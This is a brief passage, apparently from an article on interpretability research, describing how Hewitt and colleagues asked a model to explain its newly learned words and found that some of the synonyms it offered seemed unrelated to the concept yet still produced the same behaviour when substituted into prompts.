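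Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant, and tested its replies by substituting them for the words in prompts. Many replies made sense to people. But some of the synonyms it offered seemed unrelated to the concept, and still produced the same kind of answer. An interpreter who assumed that the model used those synonyms with their ordinary English meanings would have predicted the wrong behaviour.
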